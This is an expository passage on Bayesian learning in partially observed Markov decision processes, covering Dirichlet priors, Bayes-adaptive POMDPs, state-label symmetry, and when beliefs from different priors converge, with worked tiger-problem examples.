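The numbers φᵢ act as counts of imaginary past moves. The agent predicts a move to state i with probability φᵢ/Σφ and adds 1 to φᵢ each time it sees that move. When all the counts are 1, the density is constant, so every probability vector is equally likely. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes this flat prior as a common choice when there is no prior information.

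*A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) calls an uninformative prior a safe choice when no data are available, because data collected later will dominate it. With many states, that can take a long time. Suppose there are 100 states, and an agent has taken the same action in the same state ten times and always reached the same next state. A flat prior with a count of 1 for each possible next state has the weight of 100 imaginary moves, so the agent predicts that result with probability (10 + 1)/(10 + 100) = 0.10. If each count is 0.01, the prior has the weight of one imaginary move, and the probability is (10 + 0.01)/(10 + 1) = 0.91.

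An agent with the flat prior must see the same move 98 times before it assigns a probability of one half to seeing it again. With five actions, the model has 500 rows, so learning a deterministic world even to that standard would take 49,000 moves.

But small counts aren't neutral either. They express a belief that each action nearly always leads to the same few places.

| Prediction with 100 states | Counts of 1 | Counts of 0.01 |
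|---|---|---|
| The second move repeats the first | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| After ten moves to one state, the next goes there too | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| After ten moves to ten different states, the next goes somewhere new | 0.82 | 0.08 |

If the action scatters the agent evenly over all 100 states, the correct answer in the last row is 0.90, and the flat prior is much closer. A designer therefore has to decide how predictable the world is likely to be. Carnap's later work represents this choice with a parameter, λ, which sets how fast predictions approach the observed frequencies. For a Dirichlet prior with equal counts, λ is the sum of those counts. As λ grows without limit, the prior approaches the uniform prior over histories and learning stops.

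Some methods set certain counts to zero. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) does so for problems in which the agent sees the state, where one observed move is enough to make a zero count positive. This would not work with hidden states, because the agent has to infer which move took place and would never infer one to which it gives zero probability.

### Models as part of the hidden state

When the agent can't see the state, it doesn't know which count to increase. Ross and colleagues deal with this by making the counts part of what is hidden. In their Bayes-adaptive POMDP, a "hyperstate" (s, φ, ψ) consists of the current state, the transition counts and the observation counts. The agent starts with its usual belief over s and one set of prior counts. After action a and observation z, it updates as follows:

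1. For every hyperstate (s, φ, ψ) that is still possible, consider every next state s′.
2. Multiply the probability of the hyperstate by the predicted chance of moving from s to s′ and the predicted chance of observing z in s′, both from the current counts.
3. Add 1 to the transition count for that move and 1 to the observation count for z in s′.
4. Combine any identical hyperstates and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

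Each hyperstate contains the counts that would be correct if a particular sequence of states had occurred. The result is an ordinary POMDP with a known model but infinitely many states. An optimal policy balances what the agent would learn about the world from an action against the reward the action would bring.

In Ross and colleagues' version of the tiger problem, the agent knows how the tiger moves but not how accurate its own hearing is. Its prior for each tiger position has a count of 5 for the correct sound and 3 for the wrong one, so it expects to hear correctly 62.5 per cent of the time. Suppose it starts from 50/50 and hears "left" twice. If the tiger is on the left, the probability of two correct sounds is 5/8 × 6/9 = 0.417. If the tiger is on the right, the probability of two wrong ones is 3/8 × 4/9 = 0.167. The probability that the tiger is on the left is therefore 0.71.

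An agent that was sure its accuracy was 62.5 per cent would reach 0.74. The learner is more cautious because a first mistake would make a second more likely. It has also updated its counts of how often it hears correctly, which are now 7 correct and 3 wrong if the tiger is on the left, and 5 and 5 if it is on the right.

The difficulty is the number of hyperstates, which can reach S^(t+1) after t steps. With two states, that is about two million after 20 steps. Ross and colleagues prove that a finite version can come as close to the optimum as the designer likes. Once a count is large, adding 1 to it hardly changes any prediction, so the agent can stop counting at some limit. But for a tiger game with a discount factor of 0.75, their formula requires a limit of about 393,000 on the total count for each state and action to guarantee an expected reward within 1 point of the optimum.

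In practice, they planned a few steps ahead and kept only a handful of hyperstates. They tested this approach on three problems, including Follow and RockSample. In Follow, a robot has to stay close to one of two people who move differently, without being told which one it is following. In RockSample, a robot uses a sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting.

| Problem | What the agent has to learn | Prior | Truth |
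|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Accuracy of its hearing | 62.5%, from 8 counts per position | 85% |
| Follow, first person | Chances of staying or moving north, east, south or west | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, from 10 counts | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Follow, second person | The same | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, from 10 counts | 0.1, 0.05, 0.8, 0.03, 0.02 |
| RockSample | Sensor accuracy at each distance | Four random candidates, with accuracies from 0.45 to 0.95 | Perfect at the rock, falling with distance |

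In 100 episodes of the tiger problem, an agent that kept only two well-chosen hyperstates learned well, while one that kept 64 random samples did much worse. In Follow, keeping 64 random samples did not improve on the prior, but keeping 16 hyperstates chosen to preserve the expected reward did. The RockSample robot kept the 16 most probable hyperstates, and after about 50 episodes it did as well as a robot that knew its sensor.

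Ross and colleagues also varied the RockSample prior. They gave the robot an initial count of 1 for wrong readings and 2, 4, 8 or 16 for correct ones. With every prior, the robot came close to the best possible reward within 100 episodes, but with the most confident one, which implied an error in 1 reading out of 17, it collected poor rewards early on and took about 80 episodes to recover. When they centred the prior on the true accuracies, its width made little difference.

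These results cover only part of the problem, because in each experiment the agent already knew either the transition probabilities or the observation probabilities. Ross and colleagues warn that an agent that must learn both from uninformative priors, without seeing its rewards, may settle on a wrong model.

The construction is still in use. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) defines the problem with the same two sets of counts, and *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) illustrates the approach with a medical example.

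### Which state is which

The names of the hidden states can lead to a wrong model. Let θ be a model and σθ the same model with its states renamed. Observations don't include state names, so both models give every history of actions and observations the same probability. If the prior also gives them the same density, then by Bayes' rule their posterior densities are equal too.

The observation probabilities, averaged over the posterior, are therefore the same for every state. An agent that tracks its state with this averaged model learns nothing about that state from its observations, no matter how much data it collects.

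Suppose an agent in the tiger problem knows that its hearing is either right 85 per cent of the time or wrong 85 per cent of the time, and gives each case probability 1/2. The sounds are informative under either model, but under the average of the two, each sound is equally likely wherever the tiger is. Here even the exact posterior keeps the tiger's position at 50/50, because any sequence of sounds is just as likely with the tiger on the left and mostly right hearing as with the tiger on the right and mostly wrong hearing.

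Statisticians call this label switching in hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions or rewards. *On the equivalence between standard and sequentially ordered hidden Markov models* (2012) states the symmetry condition formally and gives an equivalent model that numbers states in the order they first appear. *Posterior consistency for nonparametric hidden Markov models with finite state space* (2013) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true model and its relabelled copies. There can be six of these versions with three states and about 3.6 million with ten.

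Any relabelled copy of the model is adequate for predicting observations. An agent that plans with the full set of hyperstates also avoids the errors caused by averaging, because each hyperstate keeps its own counts. The state labels matter when the agent has to connect a state with something outside the data, such as a reward.

*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) considers models in which two hidden states produce each observation with the same probability. If a class of models allows this, no method can reliably recover every model in the class, even when any relabelled copy of the true model counts as correct.

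### Breaking the symmetry

The simplest remedy is a prior that distinguishes the states. *Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2024) does this by sorting the states by a parameter, such as the average observation each produces, or instead relabels posterior samples afterwards so that their state labels match. In the tiger problem, state 1 could be the state more likely to produce the sound "left". This labelling gives the agent a usable model but doesn't tell it which door state 1 refers to.

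Ross and colleagues' tiger prior uses counts of 5 and 3, so the agent starts out believing that its hearing is probably right more often than wrong. With counts of 4 and 4, it would stay at 50/50 on the tiger's location whatever it heard, unless it could also see its rewards. The experiment's success therefore depends on a small piece of prior knowledge that happens to be true.

A language model can now supply such knowledge. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) used one to write candidate POMDPs as code from a description of the task, ten demonstrations and a list of named state variables, such as the agent's position and direction. Their method, Pinductor, has no access to the hidden states, so it scores each candidate by how well it explains the observations and sends it back for revision.

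On an easy version of Minesweeper, Pinductor earned an average reward of 0.68, compared with 0.72 for a similar method that sees the hidden states while it learns. On a block-stacking task, Pinductor earned only 0.16, compared with 0.35 for the other method. Part of this gap arose because hidden blocks are hard to track, since even the true model earned only 0.26 with the same tracking and planning methods. Six and colleagues attribute the rest to one rule about what the gripper does at the end of a row. The demonstrations didn't determine this rule, so the language model had to guess it, and further interaction did not reliably correct the guess. When the researchers sent an identical request 50 times, 36 per cent of the replies contained an exactly correct model of this task.

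The language model also writes the distribution of starting states. Pinductor's score omits the first observation and tests this distribution only through what the agent sees after its first action, so an error that the first action hides can go undetected.

Another remedy is to fix the sensor model in advance. Ross and colleagues point out that manufacturers often state a sensor's accuracy, and *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) assumes known sensor noise in a grid world where the agent sees a noisy version of its position. If every state has its own known pattern of observations, renaming the states would contradict the sensor model, so the symmetry disappears.

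In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one model from its posterior instead of averaging them, and acts optimally for that model, so the states have definite observation probabilities. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this method learns at the best possible worst-case rate under any prior when the agent can see the state. With hidden states, the sampled model can still have the state names swapped. In the example with the ears, the agent draws the wrong model half the time. It then opens the left-hand door after hearing the tiger on the left twice, and the tiger is behind that door with probability 0.97.

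If the agent can see its reward, it learns from that one mistake that the tiger was there, which multiplies the odds in favour of normal ears by 32. This is why Ross and colleagues say the problem goes away when the agent observes its rewards and includes them in its update. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026), which learns models from random exploration, likewise treats rewards as observations when the agent has to learn them.

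An agent can also ask for help before it makes the mistake. In *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement* (Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy, 2012), the agent can ask an expert which action to take. For each action, it calculates the loss compared with the best action under each possible model, then averages these losses over its belief about the models. If even the smallest average loss is greater than the penalty for asking, it asks.

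In the example with the ears, at a discount factor of 0.75, opening either door after two sounds from the left loses about 52 points on average. Listening again loses about 1.9 points under either model, because the agent should already be opening a door. The agent therefore asks an expert if the penalty for asking is less than 1.9 points. An expert who knows how well the agent hears will name the right-hand door if the agent's ears are normal and the left-hand door if they are swapped, so one answer shows which model is correct.

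## How beliefs from different priors converge

An agent that knows its model can still start with the wrong prior over states. Suppose a second agent starts with the correct prior and sees the same actions and observations. Filter stability means that the two agents' beliefs converge as observations arrive. This can happen because the state changes so randomly that its starting point stops mattering, or because the observations reveal enough to correct the error.

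### What convergence means

In McDonald and Yüksel (2021), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors and Controlled Filter Stability in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, the correct prior generates the states and observations, and the wrong prior covers it. The two beliefs can then merge in several senses:

- Weak merging means that the two agents' expected values of any bounded, continuous function of the state converge.
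- Merging in total variation means that the total variation distance between the beliefs goes to zero.
- Merging in relative entropy means that the KL divergence of the wrong belief from the correct one goes to zero.

Each sense implies the one before it. Merging in KL divergence implies merging in total variation because twice the squared total variation distance is at most the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). With finitely many states, weak merging and merging in total variation are equivalent.

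On a continuous line, two beliefs can have nearly equal means and still differ substantially in total variation distance. Suppose a robot stands still and takes position readings with a noise variance of 1. Two agents have Gaussian priors with variance 1, centred 10 metres apart. After 99 readings, their estimates are only 0.1 metres apart, so they agree for most practical purposes. But the total variation distance is still 0.38, because each belief has a standard deviation of only 0.1 metres.

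Merging can also happen almost surely, meaning on every sequence of observations except a set with probability zero, or only in expectation. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so almost sure merging implies merging in expectation. Convergence rates are usually stated for the expected distance, so an unlucky run of observations can keep two agents' beliefs apart for much longer.

### Why actions complicate the theory

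Most of the theory concerns hidden Markov models, in which the state and observation together form a Markov chain. In a POMDP, the next state also depends on the action, and the agent may choose that action using everything it has observed. McDonald and Yüksel point out that the state and observation together then no longer form a Markov chain in general, so results for hidden Markov models don't carry over directly.

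The policy can also determine how much the agents can learn. If a robot keeps its camera off, two agents with different priors get no observations that could correct those priors. McDonald and Yüksel therefore define stability with respect to a particular policy.

Linear systems with Gaussian noise are an exception. A known action shifts both agents' estimates by the same amount, so the gap between them is the same under every policy. If the robot above also drifts randomly, with a variance of 1 per step, each new reading will in the long run cut the gap to 38 per cent of its previous size.

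In other problems, a proof of convergence needs some feature of the model that holds whatever the agent does. One candidate is that every action randomises the state by at least some minimum amount. Another is that the sensor works the same way however the agent reached its current state.

### Transitions that forget

The Dobrushin coefficient measures how quickly transitions erase the past. Take two current states and the same action, and add up the smaller of the two probabilities of reaching each next state. This overlap is 1 if the two states lead to the same distribution and 0 if they can never lead to the same place. The coefficient is the smallest overlap for any pair of states and any action:

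δ(T) = min Σₓ min(T(s, a, x), T(r, a, x)), over all s, r and a

The coefficient δ(Q) measures the sensor in the same way, by comparing the observation probabilities in two states. Let dₙ be the total variation distance between the beliefs after n steps. McDonald and Yüksel use a bound from their earlier work:

E[dₙ₊₁] ≤ α E[dₙ], where α = (1 − δ(T))(2 − δ(Q))

The first factor, 1 − δ(T), comes from the prediction step. Two beliefs at distance d agree on 1 − d of the probability. The transition sends at least a fraction δ(T) of the rest to the same states under both beliefs, so the distance afterward is at most (1 − δ(T))d.

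The second factor comes from Bayes' rule and is never below 1. Let p and p′ be the two predicted beliefs, and let p(o) and p′(o) be the probabilities they give to observation o. Averaged over observations, the sum of absolute differences between the updated beliefs is

Σₒ Σₛ O(s, o) |p(s) − p′(s) p(o)/p′(o)|

Adding and subtracting p′(s) inside the bars shows that this is at most the difference between the beliefs plus the difference between their predicted observations. The second difference is at most 1 − δ(Q) times the first, so the sum is at most 2 − δ(Q) times the difference between the beliefs.

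An observation can increase the expected distance between two agents' beliefs. Suppose a building has two floors with two rooms each, and the sensor reveals only the floor. One agent holds the correct belief, which is (0.5, 0.1) for the rooms on the first floor and (0.4, 0) for those on the second. The other agent believes (0.49, 0.01) and (0.4, 0.1). The two beliefs are 0.1 apart. Once the agents know the floor, their beliefs are 0.147 apart on the first floor and 0.2 apart on the second, for an average of 0.168.

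Suppose that the tiger switches doors with probability 0.3 at each step, and the agent hears it correctly with probability 0.85. The rows of the transition table are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), which overlap by 0.6. The sensor's rows overlap by 0.3. So α = (1 − 0.6) × (2 − 0.3) = 0.68, and after ten steps the expected distance is at most 0.68¹⁰, or about 0.021. If the tiger switches with probability 0.1 instead, α = 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36, which is greater than 1, so the bound is uninformative.

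This is a weakness of the bound. With only two states, the expected distance after an observation can be worked out exactly. It is the distance before the observation multiplied by

Σₒ O(left, o) O(right, o) / p′(o)

For a sensor with an accuracy of 0.85, this factor equals 0.1275/(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the wrong agent assigns to hearing the tiger on the left. Since q lies between 0.15 and 0.85, the factor is at most 1. If the tiger often switches doors, q stays away from those extremes, which makes the factor smaller.

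| Chance of switching | Sensor accuracy | α | Largest true factor per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.52 | 0.32 |

With a switching probability of 0.1 and the 0.85 sensor, the expected distance is in fact below 0.006 after ten steps. The table also shows that a better sensor makes α worse, although it makes the beliefs converge faster. This is because the bound accounts only for the ways an informative sensor can move beliefs further apart.

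If δ(T) is above 1/2, α is below 1 for every sensor, but few POMDPs come close to that. A robot in the lobby and a robot on the roof cannot reach the same place in one step, so δ(T) = 0. The coefficient is also the minimum over all actions, so a single action that leaves the state unchanged makes it zero. Listening is such an action in the standard tiger problem, so any convergence there has to come from the sounds.

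### Observations that inform

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a convergence theorem that needs no assumption about transitions or sensors. Suppose two people hold different probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. The first distribution is the true one, and the second covers it, meaning that it gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the first. As the two people watch the same sequence, their predictions of the entire future almost surely merge in total variation. If one prior over states covers another, then under the same policy the distribution over observations that it implies also covers the other's.

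A simpler version of this result follows from the earlier bound on total prediction error. The expected KL divergence between the two agents' predictions is non-negative at each step and has a finite sum over infinitely many steps, so it must shrink towards zero.

But the theorem is about what the agents will see next. They can agree perfectly about that while disagreeing about the hidden state, if the state has no effect on the observations. Observability excludes this possibility. As Golowich and colleagues define it, following Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, a sensor is γ-observable if, for every pair of beliefs b and b′,

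Σₒ |b(o) − b′(o)| ≥ γ Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|

where b(o) is the probability that belief b gives to observation o. If predictions are within ε of each other, beliefs must be within ε/γ. For a sensor that reports the true state with probability γ and otherwise picks a state at random, the two sides are equal. The tiger's listener is such a sensor with γ = 0.7, because an accuracy of 0.85 is the same as hearing correctly 70 per cent of the time and guessing the rest.

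Checking pairs of states isn't enough, because the condition has to hold for beliefs. Suppose there are four possible sounds. State A produces sound 1 or 2 with equal probability, B produces 3 or 4, C produces 1 or 3, and D produces 2 or 4. Any two of these states have clearly different sound distributions. But an agent split evenly between A and B predicts all four sounds with equal probability, as does an agent split evenly between C and D, so γ = 0. γ is also always 0 when a sensor has fewer possible observations than there are states.

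McDonald and Yüksel use a related condition that also works for continuous states. A system is one-step observable if, for any bounded continuous function of the state, observations can be scored so that the expected score in every state is as close as desired to the function's value there. In the tiger problem, a sound from the left can score 1.214 and a sound from the right −0.214. The expected score is then 1 if the tiger is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, so an agent's expected score equals its probability that the tiger is on the left. Once two agents' predictions of the next sound merge, their expected scores merge, and so do their beliefs about the tiger.

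This reasoning still holds when the agent can act, because it uses only the next observation and the agent's policy doesn't change how the sensor works. Versions that use several observations are harder to extend because the agent's actions affect which observations come later.

### Why the average divergence never rises

Blackwell and Dubins give no rate of convergence. Golowich and colleagues derive one, starting from the identity that underlies the limit on total prediction error, which has a short proof.

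Let b and b′ be the beliefs just before an observation, with b the correct one. Together with the sensor model, each gives a joint distribution over states and observations:

P(s, o) = b(s) O(s, o) and P′(s, o) = b′(s) O(s, o)

The divergence between these can be written in two ways. In the ratio P/P′ the sensor probabilities cancel, which leaves

KL(P || P′) = KL(b || b′)

Alternatively, one can write P(s, o) as the probability of the observation multiplied by the updated belief bₒ(s), and do the same for P′. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

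KL(P || P′) = KL(b(o) || b′(o)) + Σₒ b(o) KL(bₒ || b′ₒ)

Setting the two equal gives

Σₒ b(o) KL(bₒ || b′ₒ) = KL(b || b′) − KL(b(o) || b′(o))

The left-hand side is the expected divergence after the observation, and the term subtracted on the right is never negative, so an observation can't raise the divergence in expectation. Transitions can't raise it either, because passing two distributions through the same random process never makes them easier to tell apart.

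A single observation can still push beliefs apart. This can happen to the two agents from the start of the report when the tiger is placed at random. One has the correct 50/50 prior, and the other assigns probability 0.99 to "left".

| | P(left), correct agent | P(left), wrong agent | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before listening | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.61 |
| After a sound from the left | 0.85 | 0.998 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
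| After a sound from the right | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.06 |

After a sound from the right, the correct agent's belief changes substantially, while the other agent's hardly changes. The two sounds are equally likely, so the average divergence after hearing one is 1.30, which is 0.32 less than the initial divergence. This decrease equals the KL divergence between the agents' predictions of the sound.

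### From a slow rate to a fast one

The identity gives a rate if a large divergence between beliefs always means a large difference between predictions. By Pinsker's inequality and observability, each observation lowers the expected KL divergence by at least

½ γ² (Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)|)²

The sum inside the brackets can be as small as a constant times the KL divergence, so the guaranteed drop from each observation is proportional to the square of the divergence. When the divergence is 0.01, an observation may remove only about 1 per cent of it, and when it is 0.001, only 0.1 per cent. If each step removes only the guaranteed amount, the divergence after n steps is roughly proportional to 1/n. Even-Dar and colleagues obtained a polynomial rate of this sort. The decline would be exponential if the sum were always at least proportional to the square root of the divergence, because each observation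 would then remove a fixed share of it.

The slow case arises when the agents disagree about something unlikely. Suppose the correct probability that the tiger is on the right is 0.01, and the other agent thinks it is 0.001. After one sound:

| | Probability | KL divergence | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before listening | – | 0.0141 | 0.119 |
| Sound from the left | 0.843 | 0.0025 | 0.050 |
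| Sound from the right | 0.157 | 0.0751 | 0.274 |
| Average after listening | – | 0.0139 | 0.085 |

The average KL divergence barely changes because a large fall in most cases offsets a large rise in a few. The average of its square root, which gives less weight to the rare large values, falls by 28 per cent.

Golowich and colleagues turn this into a proof with two cases. In one, the divergence varies a lot from one observation to another, as it does here, so the expected square root falls by a fixed share. In the other, it varies little. Observability then implies that the disagreement is spread fairly evenly over the likely states and not hidden in a rare one. The beliefs are then far enough apart, relative to the square root of the KL divergence, for the average divergence itself to fall by a fixed share. Combining the cases, they show that one observation multiplies the expected square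 root by at most

1 − γ² / (2¹⁴ max(1, KL(b || b′)))

The KL divergence in the denominator weakens the result when the agents disagree strongly. A run of misleading observations can make the divergence jump, so the proof uses the limit on probability ratios described earlier, under which very large jumps are rare. The number of steps needed to bring the expected distance down to ε is then proportional to 1/γ², but it grows with the square of log(1/ε), so convergence is not quite exponential.

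A second proof removes the square by measuring disagreement differently. It uses the Rényi divergence of order 2,

D₂(b || b′) = log Σₛ b(s)²/b′(s)

and tracks the square root of exp(D₂/4) − 1. The exponential makes large disagreements count for much more, so if the average of this quantity is small, large jumps must be very unlikely. The proof again separates observations that produce a lot of variation from those that don't, and it shows that the average shrinks by a constant factor at every step. Golowich and colleagues summarise the result, for a wrong agent that starts from a uniform belief, as

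E Σₛ |bₜ(s) − b′ₜ(s)| ≤ (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ S

This holds for any policy and any transitions, including ones that never mix. For a prior whose smallest probability is m, 1/m replaces S, as in the earlier bounds.

### How many sounds the tiger takes

In the tiger problem, γ⁴ = 0.24 and S = 2. The formula bounds the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, so that distance is at most 0.76ᵗ. This bound falls below 0.01 after 17 sounds.

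But that figure depends on an informal statement of the theorem, which leaves out the constants. In the formal version, a number of steps proportional to log(S/ε)/γ⁴ is enough, and the proof gives a bound of 4S(1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰)ᵗ. Since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion, the agent would have to listen about 27 trillion times by this bound.

Suppose the correct agent knows that the tiger is on the left, while the wrong agent starts at 50/50. After hearing c more correct sounds than incorrect ones, the wrong agent assigns a probability of 1/(1 + 5.67ᶜ) to the tiger being on the right, which is the distance between the two beliefs. Averaging over the possible sounds gives an expected distance of 0.26 after one sound, 0.10 after three, 0.046 after five and 0.0098 after nine. No other true prior gives a larger expected distance from a 50/50 start.

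| Method | Sounds until the expected distance is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 9 |
| Informal statement, (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ S | 17 |
| Constants in the KL proof | About 970,000 |
| Constants in the Rényi proof | About 27 trillion |
| Dobrushin bound, α = 1.7 | No guarantee |

The theorem shows how the time to convergence depends on the number of states and the accuracy required, but a designer who wants the time for a particular agent should calculate or simulate it.

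The dependence on γ in the KL proof cannot be improved. Golowich and colleagues show that for a state that never changes and a sensor only slightly better than guessing, the number of observations needed grows at least as fast as 1/γ². If listening gives the tiger's correct location only 55 per cent of the time, γ falls from 0.7 to 0.1, and the agent must listen about 600 times instead of nine.

The same example limits how fast predictions merge in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. For any small ε, there is a problem in which the agents' predictions still differ by an amount proportional to ε after 1/ε² observations. Predictions therefore don't always merge exponentially fast, which is why Golowich and colleagues couldn't simply combine an improved version of the theorem with observability.

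### A weaker condition

This observability condition is strong, because each observation must carry information about every feature of the state. In the earlier example of a tiger that can sit or stand, γ = 0, because two agents can disagree about posture and still assign the same probability to every sound. The Dobrushin coefficient is also 0, because the tiger never changes doors. Neither result applies, but the two agents should still end up agreeing if the tiger changes posture at random with probability 0.1 at each step. The sounds reveal which door the tiger is behind, and the random changes alone shrink the initial disagreement about posture by a fifth at every step.

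The general form of this condition is detectability. It requires that any difference between two priors disappear on its own over time if it never shows up in the observations. If the tiger never changed posture, the model would not be detectable, and the agents could disagree about posture forever.

Mehta (2026), in *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models*, gives a new proof that detectability leads to convergence. It covers models with finitely many states and observations and no choice of actions, so it applies to an agent that does nothing but listen. If each prior covers the other, any one of these conditions is enough:

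- The chain of states forgets its starting point in the long run, and every observation is possible in every state.
- Any two different priors lead to different distributions over sequences of observations.
- The model is detectable, and every observation is possible in every state.

The first condition is much weaker than a positive Dobrushin coefficient, because the forgetting may take many steps. It covers a robot that wanders at random through a large building, if its sensor is noisy enough to produce any reading anywhere. Without the requirement about observations, two agents' beliefs may never converge, even if the chain forgets its starting point. The second condition allows evidence to build up over time, so two corridors can look the same if they lead to different rooms. With S states, S − 1 observations are enough to reveal any difference that observations can ever reveal.

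Ramon van Handel and others had already used probabilistic methods to work out when such filters are stable. Mehta derives the conditions from an optimal control problem. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Rudolf Kalman had shown that estimating a hidden state and controlling a related system are two forms of the same problem. Researchers had doubted that this duality could explain stability in other systems.

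The proof works backwards from the end of a run. Take the state that the world is actually in at that point, and divide the correct agent's probability for it by the wrong agent's. Let y(s) be the expected value of this ratio if the world started in state s. Mehta shows that

E[χ²] = Σₛ (b₀(s) − b₀′(s)) y(s)

where b₀ and b₀′ are the two priors and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the final beliefs, Σₛ (b(s) − b′(s))²/b′(s). If this goes to zero, so do the KL divergence and the total variation distance. Both priors add up to 1, so the right-hand side is zero whenever y is the same for every starting state.

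In the example with priors of 50/50 and 0.99, before any listening, the ratio is 0.51 for "left" and 50 for "right", and the chi-squared divergence is 24.3. After one sound, the expected ratios are 0.75 and 26.0, and the expected divergence is 12.4. As the agents keep listening, both ratios approach 1.

To show that y flattens out in general, Mehta follows the variance of the expected ratio backwards through the run. It can only fall, and the total fall is limited because the ratio stays within fixed limits. A long enough run must therefore contain a stretch in which the variance hardly falls. Mehta's main lemma is that if the variance does not fall at all over a stretch of a certain length, it must already be zero there. A limiting argument extends the lemma to stretches where the variance hardly falls, so the variance at the start of the run goes to zero as the run gets longer. Mehta also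 proves a converse, that if the lemma holds for all priors and all lengths, the model must be detectable.

The theory also gives a minimum rate at which the variance shrinks. The Poincaré constant, which depends on the current belief, sets this rate, and a designer can compute it by solving an eigenvalue problem. If every state can eventually lead to every other, without a fixed cycle, and every observation is always possible, the belief of the agent with the wrong prior never gets too close to ruling out any state. The constant then stays above a positive minimum, and convergence is exponential.

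This method is harder to apply to the ordinary tiger problem, because the tiger doesn't move while the agent listens. As the agent becomes more certain of one door, the Poincaré constant might approach zero. Mehta leaves open how the constant behaves in such cases. For two doors, the direct calculation above can be used instead, but there is no equally simple formula for a robot that gradually works out which of a hundred sealed rooms it is in.

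## When different priors never converge

A robot in one of a hundred sealed rooms can work out from its sensor readings which room it is in, as long as its prior gave that room some probability. If the prior gave the room zero probability, no reading can change that. Two agents can also disagree forever when neither has ruled anything out. This can happen because the observations carry no information about the point in dispute, or because one agent never takes the action that would settle it.

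### States ruled out at the start

Observations alone can't raise a probability of zero. The prediction step can, but only if a state the agent still considers possible can lead to the one it has ruled out. In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so an agent that starts certain the tiger is on the left is still certain after hearing it on the right ten times in a row, even though the agent had given that sequence a probability of about 6 in a billion.

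With a noisy sensor, the agent can attribute any sound to sensor error. If its hearing were perfect, the agent would have given the first sound from the right a probability of zero, and the update formula would divide zero by zero. The agent would then have no belief, but its designer would learn immediately that the prior was wrong. With a noisy sensor, the designer can get a similar warning by recording the probability of each observation under the agent's belief.

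The usual advice is to give a nonzero probability to everything that is logically possible. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule has little downside when listening is safe. An agent that gives "right" a prior probability of one in a million needs to hear only eight more sounds from the right than from the left to bring its belief to about 50/50.

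Sometimes the rule is unnecessary. If the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 before each sound, an agent that starts out certain of the wrong door gives the other door a probability of 0.1 after one step, and from then on the sounds can correct its belief. Baxendale, Chigansky and Liptser prove a general version in continuous time in *Asymptotic Stability of the Wonham Filter*. If every state can eventually lead to every other and the sensor is noisy, an agent that starts out certain of a wrong state still ends up with the correct belief.

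When states lie on a continuous range, it can be impossible to give every possible state a positive probability. Suppose a robot is standing exactly on its charging dock. One agent knows this, while another has a Gaussian prior over positions. Each reading brings the second agent's estimate closer to the dock on average, but a Gaussian belief gives every exact point a probability of zero. The total variation distance between the two beliefs therefore stays at 1 forever, although the agents come to agree for almost any practical purpose.

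### A sensor that hides a symmetry

Suppose a system cycles through four states, numbered 1 to 4. At each step it either stays in its current state or moves to the next, with probability 1/2 each, and state 4 leads back to state 1. A sensor reports, without error, whether the state's number is odd or even. The first reading is "odd", after which one agent assigns probability 0.9 to state 1 and 0.1 to state 3, while another assigns 0.5 to each.

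If the next reading is "odd" again, the state can't have advanced, because every advance changes odd to even or back. Both agents keep their beliefs. If the reading is "even", the state must have advanced, so the first agent now gives 0.9 to state 2 and 0.1 to state 4, and the second gives 0.5 to each. At every later step, the two agents' probabilities either stay where they are or move together around the ring, so the two beliefs stay 0.4 apart.

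Both agents expect each new reading to be odd or even with equal probability, and both are right, so neither has any reason to suspect a problem. Their predictions have merged, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees only that.

Without the sensor, the agents could not tell how many times the state had advanced, and their beliefs would converge. The distance between their beliefs would halve every two steps, falling to 0.0004 after 20 steps. The sensor reveals every advance, so the original disagreement persists.

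Mehta gives the distance for any pair of priors after a first reading of "odd" as the difference between the two agents' values of b(1)/(b(1) + b(3)), where b is the prior. This distance doesn't change over time, so an agent that starts with a uniform prior over the ring stays split 50/50 between two opposite states.

Chigansky and van Handel (2009) recount the history of this example in *A complete solution to Blackwell's unique ergodicity problem for hidden Markov chains*. In 1957 Blackwell was looking for a formula for the information content of a signal like the sensor's output. He conjectured that an observer's beliefs would settle into a single long-run pattern whenever every state could lead to every other. For chains that forget their starting point, settling into a single pattern is essentially the same as filter stability. In 1975 Thomas Kaijser pointed out that one of Blackwell's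 examples refuted the conjecture.

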